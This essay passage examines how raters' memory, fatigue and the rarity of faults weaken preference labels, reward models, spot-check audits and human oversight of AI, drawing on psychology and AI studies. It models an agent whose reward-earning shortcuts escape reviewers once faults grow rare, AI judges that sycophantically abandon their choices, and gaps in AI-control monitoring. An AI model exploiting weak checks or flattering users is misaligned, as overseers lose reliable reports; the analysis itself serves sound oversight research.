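*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tests how firm people's preferences between AI responses are. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of responses. For four of the pairs, the page that asked them to justify their choice showed the response they had rejected, under a heading that said they had selected it. Participants reported only 18 of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 reported none. Psychologists call this failure to notice a swap "choice blindness."

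The result doesn't mean that 91 percent of preferences are unstable. In 69 of the 200 cases, the justification matched the response the person had chosen, and in 42 it matched the swapped one. Most of the others were too vague to classify. Some people also noticed without objecting, since nine participants who had reported no swaps described the trick afterwards. Participants also had only one response in front of them, whereas professional annotation platforms often display both.

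A change in people's later choices would show state directly. Wu cites earlier studies in which swapping people's choices between faces affected their later choices, and reversing their answers about politics shifted how they intended to vote. His own study didn't ask participants to judge the same pairs again. Its most practical lesson is that a rater's written justification for a label is weak evidence that the label records what the rater chose.

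Wu then tested how unreliable labels affect reward models. He trained two small models on about 160,000 comparisons and reversed a random share of the labels. Reversing 16 percent of the labels for one model and 33 percent for the other halved the average gap between the rewards for preferred and rejected responses. Accuracy fell only slightly. For the smaller model, it dropped by 0.9 percentage points with 10 percent of labels reversed and by 4.5 points with 30 percent.

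Part of this is how a sound reward model should behave. Reversing 16 percent of labels at random turns a 73 percent preference into about 66 percent, so the correct reward gap falls from 1 to about 0.65, while the better response still scores higher. So smaller gaps with nearly unchanged accuracy don't indicate a malfunction. But accuracy is a poor way to monitor label quality, because it may hardly change even when label quality changes a lot.

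Errors concentrated on close calls did much more harm. When Wu reversed the labels on the 30 percent of pairs with the smallest reward gaps, the signal nearly disappeared in both models. Reversing the 30 percent with the largest gaps left most of it intact. A judge's state mainly affects uncertain items, so the first test better resembles its effect. But the test is more severe than tiredness, which might make close calls random or bias some of them but is unlikely to reverse every one.

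Wu also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses. A model trained with half its labels reversed did no better than picking at random, as we would expect when the labels carry no information. But the scores it gave its picks kept rising as it had more responses to choose from, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen steady improvement.

AI judges may not provide an independent check on a drifting human either. Wu tested thirteen AI models, and the median model gave up its own choice 91 percent of the time when a user said the other response was much better and asked it to reconsider. An assistant that yields so easily could adopt the user's changed standard and present it back as a second opinion.

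### Inconsistent ratings in two datasets

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many ratings don't record a settled preference. They examined two collections of human ratings, PRISM and PluriHarms. In PRISM, they found 44 cases in which the same person gave identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

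Such repeats are close to a direct test of the stateless model, but these 44 were selected because the scores differed, so we can't use them to estimate how common the problem is. A stateless judge whose answers vary very widely could also produce these differences. The researchers classified 25 of the cases as responses reflecting no real preference, mostly because the content gave people so little to judge. If they are right, the raters in those cases had no preference for their state to distort.

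In PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were. Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the less consistent annotators changed the majority verdict, harmful or not, for 18.6 percent of prompts. The more consistent half also gave ratings about 13 points higher than the other half. If the halves were equal in size, removing the less consistent one would raise the average by about 6.6 points.

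The appendix describes a simulation with five annotators per prompt, in which 17 prompts changed verdict when the sample came only from the more consistent half, and 11 changed when it came only from the less consistent half. It is unclear how these counts relate to the 18.6 percent figure. But since selecting either half changed some verdicts, part of the effect probably comes from using few annotators on borderline prompts.

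The inconsistency measure doesn't isolate state either. It compares how much a person's ratings vary within one theme, such as privacy, with how much they vary across random sets of prompts, so someone who carefully separates mild privacy problems from severe ones would score as inconsistent. *PluriHarms* (2026) notes that its annotators were all based in the United States and that they rated prompts, not AI responses. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators would improve a reward model. Their results show that choosing whose ratings to keep can change the training signal, but not that raters' memory or tiredness caused the differences.

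### When a large pool of raters is enough

Developers can reasonably reply that a company with thousands of raters can assign comparisons at random, so one person's bad afternoon has little influence and the raters' different states average out. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk accept that this works when the effects of those states are independent and centred on a stable preference.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a version of the reply. If hidden context adds independent random noise to each response's value, with the same distribution for every response, the reward model will rank responses by their average value. The theorem covers a distracted rater who misjudges each response a little, in no particular direction. It doesn't cover tired raters who all prefer shorter responses, because tiredness affects their ratings of long and short responses differently.

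Random assignment solves the problem of tired raters seeing only the newer outputs. In the earlier example, the reward model learned a gap of 1 for older answers and 0 for newer ones. If the company shuffled the two kinds of answer across mornings and afternoons, the model would learn a gap of 0.47 for both. It would still undervalue the exception, because half of the judgments would come from tired raters and none from raters with the opposite bias.

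A larger pool of raters doesn't help with a bias that most of them share, such as the 0.12 shift in reward in Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's example. Even if a different person makes every comparison, as Cattelan's condition for independence requires, the bias remains if those people all judge at the end of a long workday or after the same training.

Averaging also requires enough reviewers, and a company may find only a handful of qualified ones for the agent that writes research papers. If they all work through the same backlog to the same deadline, shuffling the papers among them won't reduce their fatigue.

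## What a judge with memory does to spot-checking

In spot-checking, no opposing debater objects when a reviewer overlooks a fault, so the record looks the same as if the item had been sound. To interpret a clean record, we need the detection rate d, the probability that a reviewer who looks at a faulty item notices the fault. Research on searching for rare things shows that d depends on how often the reviewer has come across faults. That experience is part of the reviewer's state, but the usual formulas treat d as constant.

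### What random checks can establish

Suppose an AI system has written 10,000 answers, 20 of them are faulty, and a reviewer checks a random 500. Each faulty answer has a 5 percent chance of landing in the sample, and the reviewer then notices the fault with probability d. The reviewer therefore catches any particular fault with probability 0.05d. The chance of catching at least one of the 20 is about

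1 − (1 − 0.05d)²⁰

This comes to 60 percent when d is 0.9 and 40 percent when d is 0.5. Even a perfect reviewer would have only a 64 percent chance.

A clean record also puts an upper bound on the fault rate. If a share p of all answers are faulty, each check turns up a fault with probability p × d, and n checks in a row turn up nothing with probability (1 − pd)ⁿ. The 95 percent bound is the value of p at which such a clean run would have only a 5 percent chance of happening. For large samples it is roughly

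p = 3 / (n × d)

After 300 clean checks, the bound is about 1 percent if d is 1 and 2 percent if d is 0.5. The formula assumes that someone verifies every flag, so false alarms waste time but don't count as faults.

Random checks can also deter. Suppose an agent in training gains one point of reward for each shortcut that nobody notices and loses L points for each one that a reviewer catches. If reviewers check 5 percent of its work, a shortcut earns on average

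(1 − 0.05d) − L × 0.05d

Shortcuts stop paying once L exceeds about 21 when d is 0.9, or 39 when d is 0.5.

In all three calculations, d multiplies the amount of checking, so a reviewer who reads 500 answers and notices half the faults provides about as much protection as one who reads 250 and notices them all.

### Rare targets and missed targets

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search for targets in simulated baggage. When the share of bags containing a target fell from 50 percent to 1 percent, the miss rate rose fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016). Psychologists call this the prevalence effect, and later studies found it in airport security officers and radiologists.

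People might miss rare targets because they demand more evidence before reporting one, or because they become worse at telling targets from everything else. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) tested both explanations in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, using 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared searches in which 1 to 30 percent of displays contained a target with searches in which 40 to 60 percent did. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence, by 1.8 standard deviations on average, but their ability to tell targets from everything else barely changed. Professionals were not reliably less affected than novices.

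The true effect may be smaller. Small studies reported the largest shifts, which can mean that journals published mainly striking results, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. The direction of the effect is much more certain, since Caruso and colleagues estimate that almost any future study of this kind would also find stricter reporting of rare targets.

Most of these comparisons used targets that appeared in 2 to 5 percent of displays, and serious faults in a good AI system may be much rarer. Stephen Mitroff and Adam Biggs studied data from the game *Airport Scanner*, in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players spotted 92 percent of items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those appearing less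 than 0.15 percent of the time. Some of the rarest items may also have been harder to recognise.

The game results suggest that a reviewer's chance of catching a fault depends on how common that kind of fault is, as well as how common faults are overall. A reviewer who finds missing citations every day may still overlook the one answer that relies on an invented statute.

### Known cancers in a working clinic

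The best evidence from professionals at work comes from Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. Over nine months, they slipped 100 mammograms, half of which showed cancer, into the normal workload of 14 radiologists at a hospital. The radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising an inserted case. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 cases in a laboratory session.

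The radiologists missed 30 percent of the inserted cancers in the clinic, where about 1 percent of cases showed cancer, and 12 percent in the laboratory, where half did. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers that radiologists in their practice had missed. With only 50 cancers, the clinic's miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19 to 44 percent, but all of that range is above the laboratory's 12 percent.

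The two settings also differed in more than prevalence. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation can't explain the result, because radiologists should try harder when they believe a real patient is at risk. That is reasonable, but a false alarm also had no consequences in the laboratory, while in the clinic it could send a healthy woman for more tests. This difference could make radiologists more willing to report doubtful cases in the laboratory even if prevalence had no effect.

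False alarms fell from 27 percent in the laboratory to 20 percent in the clinic, a change small enough to be due to chance. In the standard model of detection, which represents the evidence from healthy and diseased cases as two bell curves, a stricter threshold that raised misses from 12 to 30 percent would have cut false alarms to about 10 percent. If the radiologists' attention had instead lapsed on one case in five and they had passed all of those cases, misses would have risen to about 30 percent and false alarms would have fallen to about 22 percent, which is closer to what happened.

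That calculation is rough, and ten false alarms in 50 healthy cases are too few to settle the matter. But lapses of attention also appear in laboratory studies. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) bases its conclusion on a study of 60 people who searched for targets present on either 10 or 50 percent of trials. The cause matters because telling reviewers to flag anything doubtful may correct a strict threshold, but it can't help when a reviewer reads an answer without taking it in.

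### Attention over a long watch

In a related experiment in 1948, Norman Mackworth's participants watched a hand move around a clock-like dial in regular steps and reported the rare occasions when it made a double step. They missed more double steps after the first half hour. A half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on their performance reduced or eliminated the decline, but urging them to be especially attentive had no effect. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews this experiment and the 75 years of research that followed.

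Many later experiments confirmed the decline, but researchers still disagree about its cause. In one experiment from the 1960s, a row of six disks appeared every two seconds, and people reported any row in which one disk was slightly larger. The share of such rows ranged from 2 to 36 percent. When these rows were rarer, people reported a smaller share of them and also raised fewer false alarms. Both rates also tended to fall during the session. People's ability to see the difference did not decline, so they had apparently become more reluctant to report it.

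A 1995 analysis by See and colleagues suggested otherwise. In the great majority of the 138 experimental conditions it covered, drawn from 42 studies, people became worse at telling signals from everything else. Klein and Feltmate explain why recent researchers doubt this. False alarms are so rare in many of these studies that measures of ability are unreliable, and someone who looks away or daydreams will make fewer correct detections and fewer false alarms. *Beyond detection rate* (2025) warns that most studies report only the detection rate, which can't separate these causes.

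For spot-checking, it matters more that Mackworth's signals disappeared in a moment. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a mammogram stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. The psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded in the 1970s that detection doesn't decline over a watch when the signals persist. If he was right, the vigilance decrement should affect a reviewer who reads finished answers less than a person who watches an AI agent work in real time, where a dangerous action may scroll past in seconds. Ordinary tiredness can still affect both, and so can the prevalence effect, which occurs even when people can look for as long as they like.

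### When rarity produces more alarms

Rarity can have the opposite effect when people decide which items belong to a category. Levari and colleagues (2018) had people judge items one at a time, for example by saying whether a dot was blue or purple. When blue dots became rare, people started calling some purple dots blue. The experiment in *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness*, described earlier, used the same design with 240 written statements. The share of statements describing clear symptoms fell from 33 percent to 4 percent over the session for 67 students and stayed at 33 percent for 71 others.

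A shortage of faults can make a reviewer miss real ones or treat trifles as faults. Which error it causes can depend on feedback. The table shows how people's reports changed when targets became rare in the experiments that Caruso and colleagues review.

| Task | People learned after each answer whether it was right | People got no feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting items into categories | Reported targets less readily | Reported targets more readily |
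| Judging skin lesions | Less readily | Slightly more readily |
| Spotting road hazards | Less readily | No reliable change |
| Identifying blast cells, a sign of leukaemia | Less readily | No reliable change |
| Searching for a hidden target | Much less readily | Less readily |

People learn from feedback how rare the targets are. Without it, someone who has said "no" fifty times in a row may doubt their idea of what a target looks like. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* reports that feedback has this influence when people don't already know how common the targets are. A reviewer who has heard that an AI system is nearly always right may behave as if they had received feedback.

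The kind of task matters too. People in the sorting experiments can see the whole item and only decide whether it fits the category, while people doing a search first have to find something. The reviewer of employment-law answers does both, so she could miss an invented statute in the ninth paragraph of one answer and then fail another for a clumsy heading.

The number of flags can therefore stay the same while the review gets worse. Suppose serious faults fall from 50 to 5 per thousand answers, and the reviewer catches 45 of the original 50 but only 3 of the later 5. If the reviewer also flags 42 more trivial issues than before, the total number of flags doesn't change, but the detection rate for serious faults drops from 90 to 60 percent.

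Reviewers of AI outputs often get feedback on only one kind of mistake. A colleague rechecks the answers they flag and may tell them that nothing was wrong, but they may never find out that they passed a faulty answer. The meta-analysis has no category for such one-sided feedback, but hearing only about false alarms would probably make people flag less. Some support comes from a mammography experiment by Kunar and colleagues, in which exaggerated feedback about misses had the opposite effect and made people report cancers too readily.

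### How much a clean record is worth

If the prevalence effect dominates, an improving AI system makes its own reviewers less reliable. We can roughly estimate the scale by fitting a curve to the two detection rates that Evans and colleagues measured, 88 percent when half the cases were positive and 70 percent when about 1 percent were. In the table, we assume that as faults become rarer, the log odds of noticing one fall linearly with the log odds that an item is faulty. The model is illustrative, and its figures for fault rates below 1 percent are extrapolations.

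| Fault rate to rule out | Detection rate in the model | Clean checks needed if d stayed at 88% | Clean checks needed with the model's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 33 | 36 |
| 1% | 70% | 340 | 430 |
| 0.1% | 57% | 3,400 | 5,300 |
| 0.01% | 42% | 34,000 | 71,000 |

Even with a constant d, ruling out a fault rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many checks. The fall in d increases the number of checks needed by about a quarter at a fault rate of 1 percent and more than doubles it at 0.01 percent. If reviewers noticed only 27 percent of very rare faults, as *Airport Scanner* players did with the rarest items, ruling out a fault rate of 0.1 percent would take about 11,000 clean checks.

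Audits would also exaggerate progress. In this model, when the true fault rate falls from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, the share of checks that find a fault falls from 0.70 percent to 0.057 percent, so a tenfold improvement would look like a twelvefold one.

**A long clean run.** The detection rate can also fall during a single audit, since every sound answer gives the reviewer more reason to expect another. The formula for the bound still works if we replace d with its average over the run:

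p = 3 / (n × average d)

Suppose d starts at 90 percent and halves with every 200 clean answers. The reviewer's first 300 checks are then worth about 168 checks by a perfect reviewer, and the first 1,000 are worth 252. A second thousand would add almost nothing, because the total can never exceed 260 however long the run, and the reviewer could never bring the bound below about 1.2 percent. A real detection rate would presumably level off before it reached zero, and a break or a genuine fault might restore it.

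A reviewer's second look at an answer isn't independent of the first, so checking twice catches fewer faults than two independent checks would. If a reviewer has a 70 percent chance of noticing a fault, two independent looks would catch 91 percent of faults. *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* describes an experiment in which people saw the same displays twice. In one type of display, they missed the same kind of target on both occasions 12.8 percent of the time, compared with the 6.8 percent expected if their errors were independent.

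**Deterrence.** Suppose the agent in the earlier example loses 25 points for each shortcut that a reviewer catches, and reviewers check 5 percent of its work. Shortcuts then lower its expected reward as long as the detection rate d is above 77 percent. In the model, d drops below that level once fewer than about 4 percent of the items are faulty, so shortcuts raise the expected reward again, and d recovers only when faults become more common. If training follows the reward closely and the reviewers' expectations keep up, the fault rate would settle near 4 percent instead of falling to zero. A penalty calculated from the detection rate of a reviewer who expects to find faults would be too small to deter shortcuts once faults are rare.

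### Planting known faults

An auditor can measure d directly by adding items with known faults to the stream and counting how many the reviewer catches. Evans and colleagues did this with the 50 cancers and suggest that hospitals could use the method routinely to assess their staff. Many countries already require airports to use a system called Threat Image Projection, which inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag and tells the screener straight afterwards that the threat was artificial. Screeners whose monthly results are too low have to take more training.

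But planted faults raise the prevalence, which they are supposed to leave unchanged. The 50 extra cancers increased the clinic's share of positive cases from about 0.3 percent to about 1 percent. Evans and colleagues thought this change was too small to matter, and it probably went unnoticed. On the curve used above, though, d would be 70 percent at a prevalence of 1 percent but 63 percent at 0.3 percent, so the radiologists' usual miss rate would be 37 percent, not 30.

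The problem is worse in a short audit. If d is about 70 percent, we need about 80 planted faults to estimate it to within 10 percentage points. Suppose an auditor adds them to a batch of 500 answers that contains one real fault. About 14 percent of the answers are now faulty, and the model predicts that a reviewer used to that rate will catch 82 percent of the faults, compared with 61 percent if none had been planted. To keep the share of faulty answers near 1 percent, the auditor would have to spread the planted faults over about 8,000 answers.

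The auditor can also benefit from this side effect by planting faults continually. Then d is measured under the conditions in which the reviewer always works, and the reviewer also catches more real faults. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea in four experiments in which students looked for letters hidden among similar shapes. Each target letter appeared in 10 percent of the ordinary displays. In some blocks, the researchers also mixed in 50 extra displays that always contained a target.

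The extra displays improved detection in the ordinary ones, but mainly for the kind of target they contained. In an experiment with 160 students who were looking for both T and O, some saw extra displays that contained only one of the letters. They became better at finding that letter and no better at finding the other. In a later experiment with 81 students, 80 percent of the extra targets were of one kind and 20 percent of the other. Detection of the more common kind rose from 70.5 to 78.9 percent. Detection of the less common kind rose from 66.9 to 69.9 percent, which could be due to chance.

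Eye tracking helped explain the difference. Students who had seen many extra Ts, for example, tended to look first at shapes that resembled a T. The extra displays helped even when students got no feedback on them, so Becker and colleagues conclude that the displays worked mainly by changing how common students thought each target was. Feedback may also help people find the less common kind, perhaps by showing them the targets they missed.

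An auditor who plants faults is therefore likely to overestimate d for faults of other kinds. In the experiment with 81 students, applying the 78.9 percent detection rate to every target would have given an estimate of about 21 misses per hundred, but the true figure for the less common kind was about 30. The faults people most want to find in an AI system may be ones nobody has thought to plant.

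Planting may also raise false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier project by Wolfe and colleagues that tested seven ways to help people find rare targets. Only short bursts of common targets with feedback worked, and they also led to more false alarms. Becker and colleagues saw no such increase, but their students raised false alarms on less than about 2 percent of displays in any condition. Deciding whether a legal answer is misleading is much harder than recognising a T, so reviewers could more easily miss misleading answers and raise false alarms.

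The results from real screening are mixed. Becker and colleagues cite research finding that detection rose in airports that adopted Threat Image Projection compared with airports that did not, and that screeners found the work more engaging. But those airports may have differed in other ways, and much of the performance data is classified. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each image. Planting may still be useful, since a second reader is a strong and expensive alternative.

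### From images to text and code

In most of these experiments, people spent a few seconds searching each picture. An expert may spend twenty minutes on one AI-written report, and the fault may be a wrong inference, which has no particular shape or colour. How well the findings transfer depends on what causes the effects.

A leading account of the prevalence effect involves two thresholds, one for how much evidence a person needs before calling something a target, and another for how long they search before giving up. Both have counterparts in code review, where a reviewer who expects a change to be harmless can give a suspicious line the benefit of the doubt or stop reading before reaching it. The prevalence effect therefore has a good chance of carrying over. The benefit of planted faults is less certain to carry over, because it came largely from guiding people's eyes towards certain shapes.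 Becker and colleagues suggest that planting many kinds of weapon might make people better at finding weapons in general, but say this still needs testing. A similar test could plant several kinds of security flaw in code and measure whether reviewers get better at finding others.

Categories widened in the experiment on mental illness, which used written material, although the effect was small. This widening should matter most for vague standards such as "misleading" or "unhelpful", and hardly at all for a question such as whether a program passes its tests.

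Network security is closer to AI oversight. Analysts investigate software alerts about possible attacks, and *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* describes this work as tedious, with most alerts being false. UK AISI expects something similar in AI control, which uses monitoring and restrictions to keep untrusted AI systems from doing harm. Automated filters would screen everything first, and people would confirm any costly action that followed.

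Filters raise the proportion of harmful actions among those the human sees, but not necessarily enough to avoid a prevalence effect. Suppose 0.1 percent of an agent's actions are harmful, and a filter flags 90 percent of those along with 1 percent of the harmless ones. Only about 8 percent of the flagged actions are harmful. This is 80 times the original rate, but still within the range in which laboratory studies find a prevalence effect.

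Anthropic's test of permission requests, described earlier, is close to a planted-fault audit of code work. Each tester saw only one planted dangerous command, so such commands stayed rare. But the test can't show whether rarity contributed to the low refusal rate of 13.6 percent, because no comparison group saw dangerous commands often. To find out, researchers could randomly assign testers to sessions with rare or common dangerous commands, then give everyone the same final command.

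Whatever the cause, a detection rate that low would make spot-checks very weak evidence. With d at 0.136, a reviewer who checked 500 of the 10,000 answers in the first example would have a 13 percent chance of catching any of the 20 faults. After 300 clean checks, the 95 percent bound on the fault rate would be 7.3 percent, compared with 1 percent for a reviewer who caught every fault.

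## Ways to limit, measure or allow for a judge's memory

Planting known faults measures how likely a judge is to miss a fault, which is one of the things the judge's state affects. Other remedies detect state more generally, spread its effects evenly, stop it from building up, or include it in the calculations. Each handles only some kinds of state, and several remove useful experience along with the bias.

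### Testing for state

The easiest step is to look for likely biases before anyone starts judging. *A Checklist to Combat Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing* (Draws, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) adapts twelve questions from a checklist for business decisions. One question is whether people might fix on a reference point. In the paper's example, people judging which products match the search "paella pan" are more likely to accept an ordinary saucepan after a run of products unrelated to cooking. Another question is whether people know in advance how long the task will take. Designers who find a risk can measure it, change the task, or record it as a limitation of the data. The checklist itself doesn't measure how large a bias is.

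Researchers usually measure consistency by giving the same person the same item twice. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) had 16 people label 50 items in each of four language tasks, such as spotting offensive tweets, and label them again two weeks later. People repeated their own answer 74.2 percent of the time. The figure would probably be higher for ordinary material, because the researchers chose items on which earlier annotators had disagreed.

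That result alone doesn't prove the judges have state. A stateless judge who gives one of two labels 85 percent of the time would also match their earlier answer about 74 percent of the time. Agreement that changes with the gap between the two judgments is better evidence. Abercrombie and colleagues describe two earlier studies that varied the gap, one from minutes to days and the other from a week to a month. In both, consistency fell as the gap grew, which suggests people were forgetting their first answers, changing their standards, or both.

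Abercrombie and colleagues found only 56 papers, out of more than 80,000 on language technology, that reported how well annotators agreed with themselves. Most of those that made clear how much time passed before an item was repeated had repeated it within a single session, when annotators may simply remember their earlier answers.

A coarse scale can also hide changes. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar pairs of AI responses were on a five-point scale. They rated some pairs again after a long delay, with the two responses in reverse order, and every new rating was within one point of the old one. This is evidence against large swings, but the ratings could still have been this close if everyone had become half a point stricter.

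*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) points out that repeats take time and money, and proposes a cheaper check for tasks in which people compare items. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C, so a circular set of preferences reveals inconsistency without any repeated question. This check suits the comparisons that developers use to train reward models, but it has the same weakness as a single repeat, because a stateless judge who chooses at random would produce a circle in a quarter of all triples.

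**Regressing each answer on the one before.** The regression that Mathur and colleagues used tests for state directly and needs no repeats, but small effects require a lot of data. The number of judgments needed to detect a correlation ρ between neighbouring answers is approximately

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) / ρ)² + 3

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect. For ρ = 0.03, the size of the effect among the good translation raters, n is about 8,700. One reviewer judging 50 answers a day would need 174 working days. For ρ = 0.1, n falls to about 780.

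Researchers often subtract each judge's average score to allow for harsh and generous judges. In a session of 50 judgments, this creates a false correlation of about −1/50, or −0.02, between the judge's scores, which would hide most of a real effect of 0.03. Comparing the result with shuffled copies of the same session corrects for this.

A correlation of 0.03 that fades after one item hardly matters for averages. A more useful test would show people borderline items after extreme ones, where the effect should be large. If it were as large as the 18-point gap that Eckman and colleagues reported for moderately hateful tweets, a small oversight team could detect it in a week with about 230 judgments, half made after mild items and half after severe ones.

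### A different order for each judge

Because a shared order biased all the translation raters in the same direction, Mathur and colleagues recommend giving each person a separate random order.

The employment-law example shows why this works. The borderline answer passes 70 percent of the time after a hopeless answer and 50 percent after an excellent one. If fifteen reviewers share an order that puts a hopeless answer just before the borderline one, each has a 70 percent chance of passing the borderline answer, and adding reviewers won't change that. With separate orders, in which both kinds of predecessor are equally likely, each reviewer has a 60 percent chance of passing it and the verdicts are independent, so for this one answer they behave exactly like the verdicts of fifteen stateless judges.

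Randomisation does not make individual reviewers less biased. A reviewer who happened to see a hopeless answer first still had a 70 percent chance of passing the next one. If an answer gets only one verdict, as often happens when labels are expensive, randomisation keeps the error from systematically favouring any answer but does not make it smaller. That is enough for comparing two AI systems over thousands of answers, but it does not help someone whose asylum claim depends on a single ruling.

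Giving each judge the answers in a separate order also doesn't help with fatigue that all the judges share. Shuffling spreads the tired judgments evenly over the answers, but it doesn't return any judge's pass rate to what it would be if they were rested.

Software can easily randomise the order of questions, but this can waste reading time. A reviewer who answers five questions about one contract in a row reads the contract once, but may have to read it five times if the questions are mixed with others. Designers can instead shuffle whole contracts and keep each contract's questions together, but then the five answers can influence one another. In a debate, each question depends on the previous exchange, so a scheduler can shuffle only which debates a judge sees and when.

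### Fresh judges and short sessions

Using a new person for every query eliminates carry-over between queries. The main drawback is the time needed to train each person. The table shows the options for collecting 50 judgments, assuming that each person needs 30 minutes of training, each judgment takes 5 minutes, and any two judgments by the same person in a session have a correlation of 0.05. The figures are hypothetical.

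| Judgments per person | People | Total hours | Effective sample size | Effective judgments per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 29.2 | 50 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 10 | 9.2 | 42 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 6.7 | 34 | 5.2 |
| 25 | 2 | 5.2 | 23 | 4.4 |
| 50 | 1 | 4.7 | 14 | 3.1 |

Using a fresh judge for every query is the least efficient option, and using one judge for the whole batch isn't much better. If T is the training time and c the time per judgment, the best number of judgments per person is √(T(1 − ρ) / (cρ)), which is about 11 here. If training took 20 hours, as it might for a technical specialist, the best number would be about 68. The need for expertise therefore favours long runs of judgments, in which state builds up.

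New judges also bring their own beliefs and standards, so using them replaces one judge's changing state with differences between judges. Breaks during a session relieve tiredness but don't erase what a judge has learned.

To limit anchoring, designers can record the judge's own answer before showing an AI suggestion. When Recchia and colleagues did this, participants still grew more confident in the AI's wrong answers, but the first answer is one that particular suggestion couldn't have influenced. Designers can also use these records to track reliance, since a judge who switches to the AI's answer more often each month, on similar cases, is probably coming to trust it more. The drawback is that the judge has to answer every item twice.

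### What Ought's judges lost

The research organisation Ought tried to build chains of reasoning out of brief, separate pieces of human work. The idea, called factored cognition, is that people may be able to solve a complex problem by splitting it into parts that someone can handle without knowing the rest. If so, no judge would need to remember the larger task.

Goldhaber and Evans's *Solving math problems by relay* describes an early test from 2018, in which 103 volunteer programmers worked on mathematical puzzles in relay, with input from Ought's team. Each person had ten minutes with a problem, then passed their notes and code to someone who had never seen it. They started 40 problems and solved four, after 48 hours of work in total. One of these programmers working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem.

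The comparison isn't rigorous, because the volunteers were spread thinly and many problems got only a few turns, but the failures are informative. One participant recalled needing the full ten minutes just to read the problem and the notes, and made the most progress when previous players had left a clear next step that didn't require understanding the whole problem. On another problem, a one-line bug survived to the end of a chain of 41 people because none of them had time to find it.

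Ought then turned to judging answers instead of producing them. *What we do and why* (2019) describes experiments in which a judge had to decide which of two experts was honestly describing a music review. The judge could read at most 650 characters and ask up to six questions. Each question started a new contest, in which a different judge chose between the experts' replies. One tree of questions grew for more than two months without reaching a verdict. Its 195 assignments went to only 22 people, an average of almost nine each, so people must have returned to it repeatedly. Ought had not yet shown that the method worked reliably, and had found that even skilled participants made enough mistakes that several people needed to do each piece of work.

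A simpler experiment by Ought (2020) produced clearer numbers. An expert read a film review, made a claim about it, and supported the claim with subclaims and short quotations. A second expert chose quotations to rebut it. Judges saw one step of the argument at a time, and the claim passed only if they found every step likely to be valid.

Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With the two-level arguments, the method classified 69 percent of 49 claims correctly. It accepted only one of the 25 false claims, but also only 10 of the 24 true ones. Ought chose the settings behind this result after seeing the data, and three other settings gave accuracies between 55 and 67 percent. The two-level arguments alone took 1,552 judgments, about 32 per review, to check claims about texts that one person could read in minutes.

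Some errors arose because the judges saw only short quotations, not the full review. In one case, they accepted the false claim that a film featured high-school activists, after seeing quotations that called the activists "kids" and "brats". The full review made clear that they were immature adults, but no short quotation did. With one typical choice of settings, the judges accepted nine false claims, and in eight of those cases they had overlooked that key evidence was missing. They also rejected some true claims, because a whole paragraph can convey that a film is good even if no single sentence in it does.

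These losses came mainly from giving judges very little to read, not from their lack of memory, since a fresh judge could have read the whole review. But debate relies on short queries as well as answers from fresh judges, so it has the same risk.

It was also difficult to keep judges from being influenced by earlier judgments, because many people judged several steps of the same argument and what they learned from one step could affect how they judged another. Ought calls this information contamination. The organisers avoided such assignments when they could. They also asked participants whether they had been contaminated and discarded the judgments of those who said yes, though this catches only the influence that people notice.

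Designers can write some of the missing context into the query, though this makes the query longer. *Contextualized Evaluations* (2024) reports that giving evaluators context for vague user questions raised agreement between them by 3 to 10 percentage points and could reverse which of two AI models came out ahead.

### AI judges that start from nothing

An AI model that keeps no memory between calls is much closer to the stateless judge in the theory papers. Its thousandth answer comes from the same distribution as its first if the model and its settings stay the same.

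In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) tested how consistent such judges are. Seven AI models labelled offensive language and hate speech in the 3,000 tweets from Kern and colleagues' earlier experiment. The researchers varied the task in twelve ways. They asked about the two categories together or separately, showed tweets singly or in batches of six, and did or didn't ask for a confidence score. Each model labelled every tweet three times under each design.

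When the design stayed the same, the median agreement between the three runs was 0.91 (Fleiss' kappa, calculated across all three runs at once), on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. When the design changed, the median agreement within a model was 0.76 (Cohen's kappa, calculated between two designs using each one's most common label across its three runs). Taking the most common label removes some of the random variation between runs, so that variation is unlikely to explain the drop.

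Depending on the model and design, the share of tweets labelled hateful ranged from 14.5 to 53.0 percent. This is consistent with the stateless model, because changing the design changes the query. But an AI judge can give an almost perfectly repeatable answer that depends on an arbitrary choice of format. Repeating the same call a thousand times would measure that answer precisely without revealing that it depends on the format.

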